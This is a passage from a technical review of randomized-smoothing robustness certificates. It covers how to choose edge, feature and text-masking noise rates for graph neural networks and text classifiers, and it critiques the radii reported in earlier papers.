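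Real models can come close to storing the graph. In self-training, for example, a first model labels the unlabelled nodes and a second model learns from those labels. These nodes include the test nodes, so information about the clean graph leaks into training. Gosch and colleagues found that this leak produced most of the robustness on Cora that earlier work had credited to adversarial training. When they combined self-training with strong adversarial training of a GPRGNN, its accuracy stayed almost constant under severe attacks because it had learned to match each node's features to its label and ignore the edges.

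A smoothing certificate remains valid under transductive testing because the proof holds for any base classifier, but the measured accuracy and radius don't reliably predict results on new nodes. The transductive test does match the use of some real graphs that never gain nodes, but a defender with a trusted copy of such a graph can classify that copy and doesn't need a certificate.

Later work has largely accepted the objection. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski acknowledge that their graph experiments are transductive and leave the realistic setting to future work. *EvA* uses inductive evaluation, as do Lai and colleagues, who describe most earlier certified models for node classification, including that of Bojchevski and colleagues, as transductive. Anyone relying on a transductive figure for a growing graph should retrain without the test nodes and measure again.

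### What attacks add

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under the worst attack within the budget. Running an attack gives an upper bound, because each label it changes proves the node was not safe. The true figure is known to within a small margin if the two bounds are close, but a wide gap means that either the certificate is loose or the attack is weak.

The attack has to target the smoothed classifier, since an ordinary model's labels may change when its smoothed version's labels do not. It should also be able to use the whole budget on each node separately, as the certificate assumes. An attack that shares one budget among all the test nodes gives a much looser upper bound.

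Attacks vary widely in strength. *EvA* uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a collection of candidate edge changes, combines the most damaging ones and adds random variations. On ordinary models, it lowered accuracy by about 11% more on average than the best earlier attack. In a test on Cora-ML with up to ten changes per node, it failed to change the labels of only two nodes, while PRBCD, an earlier gradient-based attack, failed on 16. PRBCD did better when only one change was allowed, so it makes sense to run both and count a node as broken if either succeeds. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) also warns against relying on one attack, because the same method has an average rank of 5.4 in one set of results and 1.3 in another.

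*EvA* also attacks smoothed models on Cora-ML, but to remove certificates rather than change labels. The edge noise was p+ = 0.001 and p- = 0.4, and the certificate covered three deletions. When the attack could change up to 5% of the edges around the test nodes, certified accuracy fell below the accuracy of a network that ignores edges, while the smoothed classifier's own accuracy stayed the same. Certified accuracy on a clean graph can therefore overstate how many nodes the classifier will certify after someone tampers with the graph, and checking the classifier's accuracy on labelled nodes would not reveal the tampering. The result is consistent with the certificates, because the attacker changed far more than three edges. A useful upper bound on robust accuracy would require an attack aimed at the labels.

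## Choosing noise for the edges of a graph

The starting range for a sweep over edge noise settings can be chosen mostly by estimating how many false neighbours the noise gives each node. In a graph of n nodes, each node has about n possible neighbours, and nearly all of those edges are absent. The noise adds each absent edge with probability p+, so each node gains about p+ × n false neighbours.

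### False edges grow with the graph

Cora-ML has 2,810 nodes, each with 5.7 real neighbours on average. An addition probability of 0.1 gives each node an average of about 281 false neighbours, and 0.01 gives about 28. Bojchevski and colleagues used 0.00002 when they certified edges and features together. That gives each node about 0.06 false neighbours on average, so about one node in 18 has any in a given noisy copy of the graph.

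The damage spreads beyond the direct neighbours, because a network with two rounds of combining uses everything within two steps of a node. At p+ = 0.01, a node's 28 false neighbours each have 28 more, which together make up around a quarter of the graph. The network then averages over a large random sample of papers, and that average is much the same for every node.

False neighbours also rarely share the node's label. Edges in a citation network help because of homophily, the tendency of neighbours to have the same label. Suppose 80% of real neighbours share a node's label and there are seven equally common labels, so a random neighbour shares it one time in seven. With p+ = 0.01 and p- = 0.6, only about 19% of the neighbours in a noisy copy have the same label, not far above the 14% expected by chance. Lai and colleagues found that heavy edge noise makes homophily collapse.

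PubMed has 19,717 nodes but only 4.5 real neighbours per node, so p+ = 0.01 adds about 197 false neighbours to each node. To keep the number of false neighbours constant, p+ has to shrink in inverse proportion to the number of nodes. A larger graph does not make up for the smaller p+ in the certificate, because the certificate's thresholds depend on p+ and not on the size of the graph.

Certifying four inserted edges at p- = 0.8 is impossible with p+ = 0, because no clean copy contains an inserted edge. A small positive p+ makes it possible, because clean copies then sometimes contain one of the four edges. Only about 4 × p+ of clean copies do, however, and the certificate has to cover the worst case, in which all the classifier's errors fall in those copies. Certification therefore requires an error rate below about 3.1 × p+.

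| Graph | Nodes | False neighbours at p+ = 0.01 | p+ for one false neighbour per node | Errors allowed for four insertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 2,810 | 28 | 0.00036 | 1 in 900 copies |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 197 | 0.00005 | 1 in 6,300 copies |
| Invented | 2,000,000 | 20,000 | 0.0000005 | 1 in 640,000 copies |

The last column uses the addition probability from the column before it. On the largest graph, even a classifier that never errs would need about three million unanimous copies to certify a prediction at 99% confidence. Insertions are therefore harder to certify on large sparse graphs, although four inserted edges may damage a node with five neighbours just as much in a small graph as in a large one.

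### What deletion noise leaves behind

Deletion noise acts only on existing edges, so its effect on a node depends on the node's degree (its number of edges), not on the size of the graph. A node with d edges keeps (1 - p-) × d of them on average and loses them all with probability (p-)^d.

| Edges before noise | All lost at p- = 0.4 | At p- = 0.6 | At p- = 0.8 | At p- = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
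| 2 | 16% | 36% | 64% | 81% |
| 6 | 0.4% | 5% | 26% | 53% |
| 20 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 1% | 12% |

A node with 20 edges can tolerate a deletion probability of 0.8 fairly well. It keeps four edges on average, and most of its neighbours share its label if the graph is homophilous. At the same setting, a node with two edges loses both in nearly two thirds of the noisy copies of the graph.

When p+ is 0, a node that loses all its edges has only its own features left. Edge noise doesn't change those features, so an ordinary graph network gives the node the same label in every copy where it is isolated. If more than half the copies isolate the node, that label wins the vote regardless of the other copies, and the smoothed classifier's prediction no longer depends on the node's edges. This happens when p- is above 0.71 for nodes with two edges, 0.89 for nodes with six, and 0.966 for nodes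 with 20.

These limits coincide with the requirement for certifying insertions. With p+ = 0, certifying r inserted edges requires (p-)^r to exceed one half, and (p-)^r is also the chance that a node with r real edges loses them all. Deletion noise strong enough to certify r insertions therefore makes the smoothed classifier label every node with r edges or fewer without using the graph. Most nodes in Cora-ML have fewer than three edges, as Gosch and colleagues note, so a guarantee against three insertions already makes the classifier features-only for most nodes. A features-only model would be just as robust for those nodes and would need no noise.

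### Accuracy measured under edge noise

Bojchevski and colleagues found that on Cora-ML, clean accuracy fell as the edge noise grew, and added edges were the hardest attack to certify against. They suggest that an attacker can easily change the predicted class of a node with few neighbours by linking it to a few nodes of another class. Setting p+, the probability that the noise adds an edge, to 0 significantly raised the certified ratio against edge deletions.

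Under edge noise, APPNP certified more nodes than the GCN or GAT, a network that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. APPNP predicts each node's label from its features, then spreads the predictions along the edges. The ranking reversed under feature noise, so a base classifier that does well against one kind of change may do poorly against the other.

The Citeseer results of Gosch and colleagues, given earlier, used p+ = 0.01 and p- = 0.6. In the 3,327-node version of that graph, this leaves each node with about one real neighbour and 33 false ones chosen at random, so it is unsurprising that the regularly trained GCN lost nearly half its accuracy. The adversarially trained GPRGNN lost very little, but with so few real neighbours it probably relied mostly on the node features.

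Wang, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation*, report what looks like a much stronger result. On Cora, a 2,708-node graph closely related to Cora-ML, their smoothed GCN had a certified accuracy of 0.55 when the attacker could add or delete up to 5 edges, 0.50 for 10 edges and 0.49 for 15. Their noise leaves each entry unchanged with probability β, which is 0.7 by default, so it flips both edges and non-edges with probability 0.3.

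Such noise would destroy almost all of the graph's structure if it were applied to the whole adjacency matrix. But in these experiments the attacker can change only the links between the target node and other nodes, so the noise has to cover only the target's row of the matrix, and the rest of the graph stays intact. The guarantee is therefore narrower than that of Bojchevski and colleagues, and does not cover an attacker who changes the neighbours' links to other nodes. It also takes more computation per node, because each target needs its own set of noisy graphs, while one noisy copy of a full matrix can be used for all nodes at once.

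Even with this restriction, the target gains about 811 false neighbours and keeps 2.8 of its 4 real ones on average. To certify 15 changes at a flip probability of 0.3, the classifier must give a node the same label in more than 99.93% of the copies. Nearly half the test nodes received the correct label that consistently. Almost all their neighbours changed from one copy to the next, so the labels can't have depended much on which neighbours a node had.

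Wang and colleagues describe the limiting case, β = 0.5, where the links are pure noise. The classifier then uses only the node features, so certified accuracy is the same at every attack size. As β rises above 0.5, accuracy without an attack improves, but certified accuracy drops faster as the attack grows. Less noise is therefore worth using only at attack sizes where it gives higher certified accuracy than β = 0.5.

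Each certified accuracy comes from 100 test nodes, so the difference between 0.50 and 0.49 is a single node and should be read with some caution. The three figures also depend on the number of noisy copies, which was 50,000 per node at 99.9% confidence. With the default of 10,000, even a unanimous vote would certify at most 14 changes, so the figure for 15 would have been zero.

Lai and colleagues argue that a larger p+ is essential for defending against inserted edges, which most published attacks use more than deletions. They call 0.1 a "modest" value and, citing Bojchevski and colleagues, say it reduces clean accuracy to below 0.5. "Modest" is hard to defend for citation networks, since p+ = 0.1 adds about 49 false neighbours for every real one in the original graph on Cora-ML, and about 440 on PubMed. The description would suit a graph of 20 nodes, where the same value adds about two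 false neighbours per node.

In their own measurements at p+ = 0.2 and p- = 0.6, ordinary smoothing scored between 14.0% and 14.7% at every radius, which suggests that the classifier had collapsed. The scores are this low because a node on Cora-ML has about 562 false neighbours and 2.3 real ones at that setting. The experiment ran out of memory on PubMed, where a single noisy copy of the graph would contain about 39 million false edges, compared with 44,324 real edges in the original.

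Such noise is attractive because certification requires a relatively low top-class probability, only about 0.978 for 20 insertions at p+ = 0.2 and p- = 0.6. With p+ = 0, the same budget would need a deletion probability above 0.966, which leaves the average Cora-ML node with 0.2 edges. Both settings leave little graph structure that an ordinary graph network can use, so any accuracy at this budget has to come from the features, either directly or through a step that uses them to clean up the noisy graph.

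### Heavier noise on small molecules

Small graphs have few absent edges to switch on. The MUTAG dataset contains 188 chemical compounds with an average of 18 atoms each, represented as graphs with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. The task is to predict whether a compound causes mutations in bacteria, so each label applies to a whole graph. Bojchevski and colleagues smoothed a graph classifier on MUTAG with p+ = 0.2 and p- = 0.4 and certified a high share of the compounds against both edge additions and deletions.

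An atom in such a molecule has two or three neighbours. The noise leaves it with about 1.3 of them and adds about three false ones. This is heavy noise, but real bonds still make up nearly a third of the total, while on Cora-ML the same setting would leave a graph in which less than 1% of the edges are real. The label also depends on evidence from all the atoms together, and edge noise does not change which atoms are present.

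The thresholds differ just as widely. At p+ = 0.2 and p- = 0.4, certifying against one insertion requires a top-class probability of 0.833. Bojchevski and colleagues used p+ = 0.00002 and p- = 0.4 for the edges of Cora-ML in their joint experiment. Those settings require a probability above 0.99998, which allows errors on fewer than 17 noisy copies in a million. They found insertions especially hard to certify in that experiment.

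It is less clear how accurate the MUTAG labels remain, because the high share is a certified ratio, which includes wrong labels. Wang and colleagues instead report certified accuracy on MUTAG of 0.45 for attacks of 5 and 10 edges and 0.40 for attacks of 15. They tested on a tenth of the compounds, so each compound changes the accuracy by about five percentage points. A classifier that always returned the more common label would have higher accuracy than all three figures, because it would be right on at least half of the compounds at any radius.

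A budget of 15 edges is also hard to interpret here, because a molecule with 18 atoms has only about 20 bonds. An attacker who changes 15 of them can produce a different compound, whose correct label may also differ. The results at one to three changes are more informative for graphs of this size.

### A worked choice for edges

In this example, an attacker can add up to three edges and delete up to two anywhere in a citation network the size of Cora-ML. The deletion-only formula and the general calculation from the section on certified radius give the top-class probability each noise setting needs to certify a prediction against any attack within these limits.

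| p+ | p- | False neighbours per node | Real neighbours left, of 5.7 | Top-class probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 281 | 2.3 | 0.939 |
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 28 | 2.3 | 0.996 |
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 28 | 1.1 | 0.957 |
| 0.0004 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 0.9999 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.985 |
| 0 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.866 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.746 |

The first three rows add too many false edges for an ordinary graph network. The fourth has tolerable noise, but the base classifier must give the same answer on nearly every noisy copy, because p- = 0.6 cannot certify three insertions by itself and p+ is too small to make up the difference. The remaining settings add no false edges. Raising p- from 0.8 to 0.85 removes about a quarter of the average node's remaining edges, but lets the base classifier err on nearly nine times as many copies. Raising it again to 0.9 removes a third of those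 left, for a smaller gain.

The first setting to try is therefore p+ = 0 and p- = 0.85, alongside p- = 0.8 and 0.9, with a separate base classifier trained for each. A node that receives the same label on 90% of its copies would pass at 0.85 with as few as 1,000 copies, because the lower bound on its top-class probability would be about 0.875.

Comparing the smoothed classifier with a features-only model, as recommended earlier for any edge certificate, could still change this choice. At p- = 0.85 the smoothed classifier ignores the edges of every node that has four or fewer, so it can outperform the features-only model only on nodes with five or more edges, or if it learned more from the features during training. With a budget of ten insertions, p- would have to exceed 0.933, and very few nodes would have enough edges for smoothing to help.

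Lighter noise is enough if the defender starts from a received graph that an attacker may already have altered, because the certificate then has to cover the changes that would restore the original graph. If the attacker can only insert edges, up to three of them, those changes are up to three deletions and no additions. With p+ = 0 and p- = 0.7, this requires a top-class probability of 0.83. The average node keeps 1.7 neighbours, and a node with two edges keeps at least one of them in 51% of the copies, so the smoothed classifier has to ignore edges only for nodes that have just one.

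## Choosing noise for node features, and how features differ from edges

At given values of p+ and p-, a certificate for node features requires the same top-class probability as a certificate for edges, but how well the base classifier performs under the noise differs. A paper in a citation network has far more words than neighbours, so the same noise leaves much more evidence in its feature row than in its row of the adjacency matrix.

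### The same noise on words and on edges

Cora-ML suits this comparison because its two kinds of row are almost the same length, with 2,879 possible words and 2,810 possible neighbours. The table uses p+ = 0.01 and p- = 0.6 for both kinds, on Cora-ML and PubMed.

| Row | Ones before noise | True ones left | False ones added | Share of ones that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, words | 51 | 20 | 28 | 42% |
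| Cora-ML, neighbours | 5.7 | 2.3 | 28 | 8% |
| PubMed, words | 50 | 20 | 4.5 | 82% |
| PubMed, neighbours | 4.5 | 1.8 | 197 | 1% |

PubMed has more nodes than Cora-ML but a vocabulary of only 500 words, so this noise damages its features less and its edges more. The number of false words per node depends on the size of the vocabulary, which can stay the same when a graph gains nodes. The same feature setting can therefore work for both small and large graphs, while p+ for edges has to shrink as the graph grows. Bojchevski and colleagues used 0.01 and 0.6 for the features of both graphs.

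Heavy deletion is also safer for words than for edges. At p- = 0.8, a paper with 51 words loses all of them in about one copy in 90,000, while a node with two edges loses both in 64% of copies. Very short texts are an exception, since a node with five words would lose them all in about a third of copies.

A reasonable starting value for p+ is the one that adds as many false words as there are surviving true ones. At p- = 0.6, this is about 0.007 on Cora-ML and 0.045 on PubMed, but p+ can be set higher. With p+ = 0.01 and p- = 0.8, only about a quarter of the words in a Cora-ML copy are true, yet the mean certified radii were larger than at p- = 0.6.

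### What feature noise does to accuracy

On Cora-ML, a GCN smoothed with feature noise was more accurate than the unsmoothed GCN, and accuracy varied by at most 2% across the main settings. Bojchevski and colleagues averaged their accuracy figures over ten random splits. Heavier noise reduces accuracy, so they went no higher than 0.1 when p+ and p- were equal.

Their published accuracy chart covers only feature noise. They report that edge noise lowers accuracy but don't say by how much, so the two effects can't be compared at matched settings.

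Differences of 2% are close to what changing the split can produce. In Scholten and colleagues' experiments, the clean accuracy of classifiers with this type of feature noise had an average standard deviation of 4% over five splits. With the same spread, an average over ten splits would have a standard error of about 1.3 points. Testing every setting on the same splits removes some of this variation, but a gain of one or two points on a single graph is still weak evidence.

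*CiDer*, by Liang, Du and colleagues, gives newer figures for four citation networks, with noise on features and edges at the same time. The feature noise used p+ = 0.01 and p- = 0.65, except on PubMed, where it used 0.07 and 0.59. The edge deletion probability was 0.66. The paper prints the edge addition probability as 0.00, but its formula makes it a small positive number. Its GCN and GAT both have two layers.

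| Graph | GCN trained without noise | GCN trained with noise | GAT trained with noise | APPNP trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 18% | 76% | 71% | 67% |
| Cora-ML | 27% | 81% | 73% | 77% |
| Citeseer | 19% | 68% | 66% | 71% |
| PubMed | 45% | 72% | 54% | 61% |

Every figure is accuracy on noisy inputs without an attack. These figures can't be used to calculate the accuracy cost, because the comparison does not include the same networks on noise-free inputs. They do confirm that the base classifier has to be trained with noise.

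The results on Cora-ML may not transfer to PubMed, where the GAT and APPNP did much worse. Liang and colleagues think networks struggle to learn from large graphs with complex noise. The share of true words in a copy is similar on the two graphs, so word noise alone is an unlikely cause. The amount of training data could also explain the gap, since 20 labelled nodes per class means 140 nodes on Cora-ML but only 60 on PubMed, but nobody has tested these explanations separately.

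Liang and colleagues found accuracy gains over an ordinary GCN when the feature noise was light. Their method also passes each noisy copy through a denoiser, a separate model trained to reconstruct the original graph using many more papers than the labelled ones. The gains may come from the denoiser, so they do not confirm that noise alone improves accuracy.

### Why feature noise may cost so little

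Bojchevski and colleagues suggest that feature noise works like dropout, a common training method that switches off random inputs so that a network can't rely too much on any of them. This is plausible for their experiment, because the first layer of their GCN has about 184,000 weights and was trained on 140 labelled papers, so it could easily have memorised accidental patterns. But they did not test this interpretation. Dropout also never adds false words, and it normally stops after training, whereas smoothing keeps the noise on and takes a vote among the resulting predictions.

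If the dropout explanation is right, the gain depends as much on the reference model as on smoothing. The training settings that Bojchevski and colleagues list include weight decay, which also limits memorisation, but no dropout. An ordinary GCN with well-tuned dropout might be as accurate as the smoothed one. Training with feature noise and then testing on clean inputs without a vote would show how much of the gain comes from training.

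Redundancy among words is another likely reason. If eight of a paper's 51 words indicate its topic and p- = 0.6, all eight disappear in only 1.7% of copies, so nearly every copy keeps at least one. The accuracy of the noise-trained networks in the table shows that noisy copies retain much of the evidence, but not whether that evidence comes from the paper's own words or from its neighbours.

Scholten and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of redundancy. In their comparison, noise that flips individual words preserved more clean accuracy than noise that removes all the features of randomly chosen nodes. Redundancy would produce this result, because a paper that loses some of its words can still be recognisable. However, they compared the best settings of each method and did not match the number of deleted words, so the result does not isolate the effect of redundancy.

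Graph networks can also recover deleted words by averaging over neighbours. If a paper and its six neighbours all contain a word, noise at p- = 0.6 deletes it from any one paper in 60% of copies, but from all seven in only 2.8%. Noise rarely adds the same false word to several of these papers, so averaging usually reduces each false word to a seventh of its full strength.

The results of Liang and colleagues fit this explanation. Under their noise, a two-layer GCN, which averages twice, beat a one-layer GCN by one or two points on the three smaller graphs and by nine on PubMed. These results don't prove the explanation, because the two-layer GCN might also be better without noise, and a second layer helped the GAT only on PubMed. A direct test would be to apply the same feature noise to a network that ignores edges and see whether it loses more accuracy than one that uses them.

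Edge noise damages the averaging, as the last section explained, and clean features can't correct that. The evidence for this explanation is better, because Lai and colleagues tested it by repairing the edges. They used node features to remove unlikely edges from each noisy copy and add likely ones before classification, and clean accuracy on Citeseer rose from 14.7% to 70.9%. The repair predicts edges from the features, so some of the gain may come from this extra use of the features rather than from undoing the damage.

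### Which changes and which models are easier to certify

Bojchevski and colleagues found features generally easier to certify than edges. Much of the difference arises because the feature matrix can tolerate a higher addition probability, p+, than the adjacency matrix. With p- = 0.6 and p+ = 0.01, a certificate for three inserted words requires a top-class probability of 0.990. For edges, p+ has to be about 0.0004 to keep false neighbours to around one per node on Cora-ML, and a certificate for three inserted edges then requires 0.9996. The base classifier can therefore err on about 25 times as many noisy copies when certifying words as when certifying edges.

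A single edge can also do more damage than a single word. Inserting a word changes one entry in one paper's features, while linking the paper to a new neighbour adds about 51 words to the average and, through the second layer, brings in that neighbour's own neighbours.

The model ranking reverses between edge noise, where APPNP is best, and feature noise, where the GAT is best. A second experiment supports the feature-noise result. Scholten and colleagues also found smoothed GATs more robust on average to feature changes, in an inductive test on Cora-ML with a different noise scheme.

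Neither paper tests why the ranking reverses. APPNP may lead under edge noise because, at every step of spreading predictions, it mixes a fixed share of the node's own prediction back in (15% in Scholten and colleagues' experiments). In a GCN, a node with 30 mostly false neighbours contributes only about 3% of its own average. The GAT's lead under feature noise has no equally simple explanation.

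Despite this lead, the GAT is a risky choice when noise also affects the edges. Liang and colleagues found that it had the lowest clean accuracy of the three noise-trained models on every graph except Cora. Low clean accuracy also limits certified accuracy. All three models take little enough compute on graphs of this size to include in the sweep.

### A worked choice for features

If an attacker can replace up to five words anywhere in Cora-ML but can't change the edges, the certificate has to cover five deletions and five additions.

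| p+ | p- | True words left, of 51 | False words added | Top-class probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 20 | 28 | 0.99995 |
| 0.002 | 0.8 | 10 | 6 | 0.998 |
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 10 | 28 | 0.990 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 | impossible |
| 0 | 0.9 | 5 | 0 | 0.910 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 5 | 28 | 0.864 |

The first setting preserves the most words, but its certificate requires the base classifier to misclassify fewer than one in 20,000 noisy copies. At p- = 0.8, the addition probability determines how accurate the base classifier must be, and if the noise adds no false words, the certificate can't cover five additions. At p- = 0.9, the certificate can cover five additions without false words, and the base classifier may misclassify up to 9% of copies.

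The sweep should therefore include p- = 0.9 with p+ at 0 and 0.01, as well as p- = 0.8 with p+ = 0.01. Deletion this heavy is not unusual for features. Scholten and colleagues used a deletion probability of 0.88 and an addition probability of 0.006 when they compared models, although they applied noise to each node with probability only 0.8.

At p- = 0.9, the network has to rely on a paper's neighbours. If eight of the paper's words indicate its topic, all eight are deleted in 43% of noisy copies. Seven linked papers on the same topic, with eight such words each, lose all 56 in only 0.3% of copies. Accuracy will probably fall most for isolated papers and for papers whose neighbours are mostly on other topics, so it is worth measuring separately for nodes with few edges.

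### Noise on edges and features together

This fallback fails if an attacker can change both matrices, because feature noise makes the network depend on edges that are no longer reliable. The certificate then needs noise on both. Edges and features need different pairs of probabilities, since p+ = 0.01 suits the words of Cora-ML but is far too high for its edges. In their joint experiment, Bojchevski and colleagues set p+ = 0.00002 and p- = 0.4 for edges, and p+ = 0.00002 and p- = 0.6 for features. A noisy copy keeps about 3.4 of a node's 5.7 neighbours and 20 of its 51 words, and has almost no false entries of either type.

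These joint certificates were slightly weaker than those for one matrix at a time, which must be because the base classifier is less consistent when it has fewer words and fewer neighbours to work with. The loss does not come from the certificate formulas. If the attacker changes only edges, the feature noise has the same effect on the original and attacked graphs and cancels out, so the required top-class probability is the same as with edge noise alone.

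When the attacker changes both matrices, the two sets of changes also share the same allowance for error. Treating p+ as zero, the certificate covers r_edge deleted edges and r_word deleted words if:

0.4^r_edge × 0.6^r_word > 2(1 - p)

A node with a top-class probability of 0.99 is safe against seven deleted words or four deleted edges. The certificate also covers deleting two edges and four words together, or three edges and two words.

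Insertions are much harder to certify than deletions at these settings, for words as well as edges. Certifying one inserted word requires a top-class probability of 0.833, but certifying two requires 0.99997. One deleted edge requires only 0.8, while one inserted edge requires more than 0.99998. These calculated values support the paper's main text and contradict an appendix, which states that additions were easier to certify than deletions in this experiment.

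Part of the difficulty is that the edge deletion probability of 0.4 is below the 0.5 needed in practice for inserted edges when p+ is close to zero. A defender who expects insertions could try p+ = 0 and p- = 0.85 for edges, with p+ = 0.01 and p- = 0.8 for features. Each pair is reasonable alone, but the accuracy of the combination is unknown and would have to be measured.

The noise probabilities also determine how much a change to a word counts relative to a change to an edge. With deletion probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, one deleted edge uses up as much of the allowance as 1.8 deleted words. This ratio does not reflect how difficult or expensive each change is for an attacker. An author can add ten words to an abstract in a minute, but can't easily remove citations from other people's papers. On a social network, someone spreading false news can rewrite a post for free, while new links may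 require fake accounts or the cooperation of real users.

A certificate for ten words is not necessarily stronger than one for three edges. Ten words are a fifth of one Cora-ML abstract, and the budget covers changes to all the papers in the graph together, while three edges are more than half of an average node's edges. The budgets for words and edges should come from separate estimates of what an attacker could change, and a report should list the certified radii separately instead of adding them.

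## Choosing masking, deletion and substitution rates for text

Noise for text usually has a single rate, the share of words that it masks, deletes or replaces, whereas noise for graphs needs separate probabilities for adding and deleting. The expected attack determines which kind of noise to use, and the number of words an attacker can change sets a minimum rate. How much accuracy falls at that rate depends mostly on how long the texts are and how many of their words indicate the right label.

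### Three kinds of noise and what they certify

Masking replaces randomly chosen words with a mask symbol and leaves the rest in place. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, introduced a version called RanMASK. Its certificate covers an attacker who replaces up to a given number of words with anything, including misspellings. It does not cover structural changes such as insertions, because a single inserted word shifts all the later ones.

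Deletion removes randomly chosen words and closes the gaps. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) adapts RS-Del, an earlier method for detecting malware, to text and extends it to more than two labels. The certificate covers changes up to a given edit distance, which is the smallest number of words that must be inserted, removed or replaced to turn one text into the other. Moving a word counts as two edits, a removal and an insertion.

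*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) proposed the third kind of noise, which swaps words for random synonyms. Two words with similar meanings share many synonyms, so the original text and an attacked version can produce many of the same noisy copies. The certificate covers only replacements from a synonym table that the defender knows in advance. Zeng and colleagues object that real attackers can use a different table, generate replacements with a language model or misspell words.

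This narrower guarantee reduces accuracy much less. Zeng and colleagues compared the methods on AG-News, a collection of short news items on four topics, using the language model BERT as the base classifier. Averaged over three test runs, clean accuracy was 94.1% without noise, 95.0% with synonym noise and 91.1% with 90% masking. Single runs of the same method differed by up to about two points, so the 0.9-point gain with synonym noise could be due to chance, but there is no sign of a loss.

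### The masking bound

Suppose a text has n words, the noise keeps k of them, and every choice of k words is equally likely. The attacker has changed r words. The mask hides all of these if the k visible words all come from the other n - r, which happens with probability:

C(n - r, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. These copies are identical for the original and the attacked text, so their labels are too. In all other copies at least one changed word is visible, and the certificate assumes that the base classifier gives the winning label to all of them before the attack and to none afterwards. If p is the top-class probability, the label is therefore safe when:

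p - 1 + C(n - r, k) / C(n, k) > 0.5

For a 40-word text with p = 0.95, noise that keeps 4 words hides all five changed words in 57% of copies. The left-hand side is then 0.52, so the certificate covers five changes. With six changes, the left-hand side falls to 0.46, below the required 0.5. Noise that keeps 12 words hides one changed word in 70% of copies but two in only 48%, so the certificate covers one change. A better base classifier would not extend it to two changes, because the left-hand side would be below 0.5 even with p = 1.

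When the noise masks each word independently at rate m, the probability of hiding all r changed words is m^r. In long texts, this gives almost the same result as masking a fixed number of words. Since the top class's probability under the noise, p, can't exceed 1, certifying a prediction against r changes requires m^r to be above 0.5. The minimum masking rate for each budget r can therefore be calculated before training.

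| Changed words to cover | Rate must exceed | Words left of 40 | Words left of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20 | 200 |
| 2 | 71% | 12 | 117 |
| 3 | 79% | 8 | 83 |
| 5 | 87% | 5 | 52 |
| 10 | 93% | 3 | 27 |
| 20 | 97% | 1 | 14 |

For a larger budget r, the noise can keep at most about 0.7/r of the words. A classifier has some chance of recognising the topic of a 400-word article from 27 random words, but very little chance of recognising the topic of a 40-word item from three.

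Deletion at the same rate gives the same condition for replacements. For attackers who only insert or only remove words, the conditions are the same as for deletion-only noise on a graph. At a rate of 90% and p = 0.95, the certificate covers 5 replacements, 6 insertions or 21 removals. An attacker who can mix all three does the most damage with replacements, so the radius for arbitrary edits is 5.

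The bound is very conservative about changed words that remain visible after masking. With 90% masking and five changed words, at least one remains visible in about 41% of masked copies, but all five do in only about one in 100,000. Zeng and colleagues point out that a few visible changes are often not enough to fool a classifier, and *RobustMask* (2025) makes the same argument for models that rank search results. A smoothed classifier may therefore withstand more changes than its certificate guarantees.

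### Published radii that are too large

Zeng and colleagues try to make the bound less cautious. An attacker gains nothing from changing a copy that already had the wrong label, so they multiply the loss, 1 - C(n - r, k) / C(n, k), by β, the share of copies that would show a changed word that had the winning label before the attack. This is valid if β is exact for the words the attacker chooses. But in their experiments they set β equal to p, because the two were close for changed words picked at random.

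An attacker picks the words that matter most. In an invented example, a ten-word film review contains the word "love", and the noise keeps two words. The base classifier labels as positive every copy that shows "love" and 60% of the others, so p is 0.68. With β = p, the test gives 0.68 - 0.68 × 0.2 = 0.544, and the review appears safe against one changed word. But an attacker who replaces "love" can reduce the positive share to 0.48 and change the label. The strict bound also gives 0.48, so it correctly does not certify the review.

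A second problem is that the published algorithm raises the number of changes until the test fails, then returns the number that failed instead of the last one that passed. The results fit this reading. Zeng and colleagues list a median of one certified word at 40% masking on AG-News and at 20% on SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences, although no rate up to 50% can certify a change, with or without their β. At masking rates of 80%, 90% and 95% on AG-News, they list medians of 3, 5 and 5 words, while Huang and colleagues list 2, 4 and 4 for the same method. The headline claims of five words on AG-News and two on SST-2 should therefore probably be four and one, and even these depend on the estimate of β.

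The error matters when choosing a rate because it makes light noise look useful. *MaskPure* (2024), which follows a similar procedure, lists one certified word at a masking rate of 10% and presents this as matching ordinary masking at 40% while using less computation. Neither setting certifies anything under the masking bound. The accuracy figures in these papers are still usable because they don't depend on the certificate.

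### What each rate costs

Huang and colleagues give the most useful accuracy figures, because they trained masking and deletion models in the same way and compared both with an ordinary model. They trained the base classifier, RoBERTa (a language model similar to BERT), on noisy texts at each masking or deletion rate. They used 1,000 noisy copies of each text to predict its label and 4,000 to certify the prediction at 95% confidence. The table shows the accuracy loss in percentage points, calculated from their results.

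| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy without noise | Masking at 80% / 90% / 95% | Deletion at 80% / 90% / 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 38 | 94.8% | 0.9 / 2.4 / 6.0 | 1.5 / 3.1 / 7.1 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 231 | 93.5% | 3.2 / 6.6 / 43.5 | 3.9 / 5.2 / 7.9 |
| Spam-assassin (emails) | 228 | 98.0% | 0.2 / 0.4 / 2.0 | 0.2 / 0.2 / 0.2 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 99.2% | 0.5 / 1.3 / 3.5 | 0.3 / 0.9 / 3.1 |
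| SatNews (satirical news) | 385 | 94.2% | 1.1 / 2.1 / 4.1 | -1.4 / 1.0 / 2.2 |

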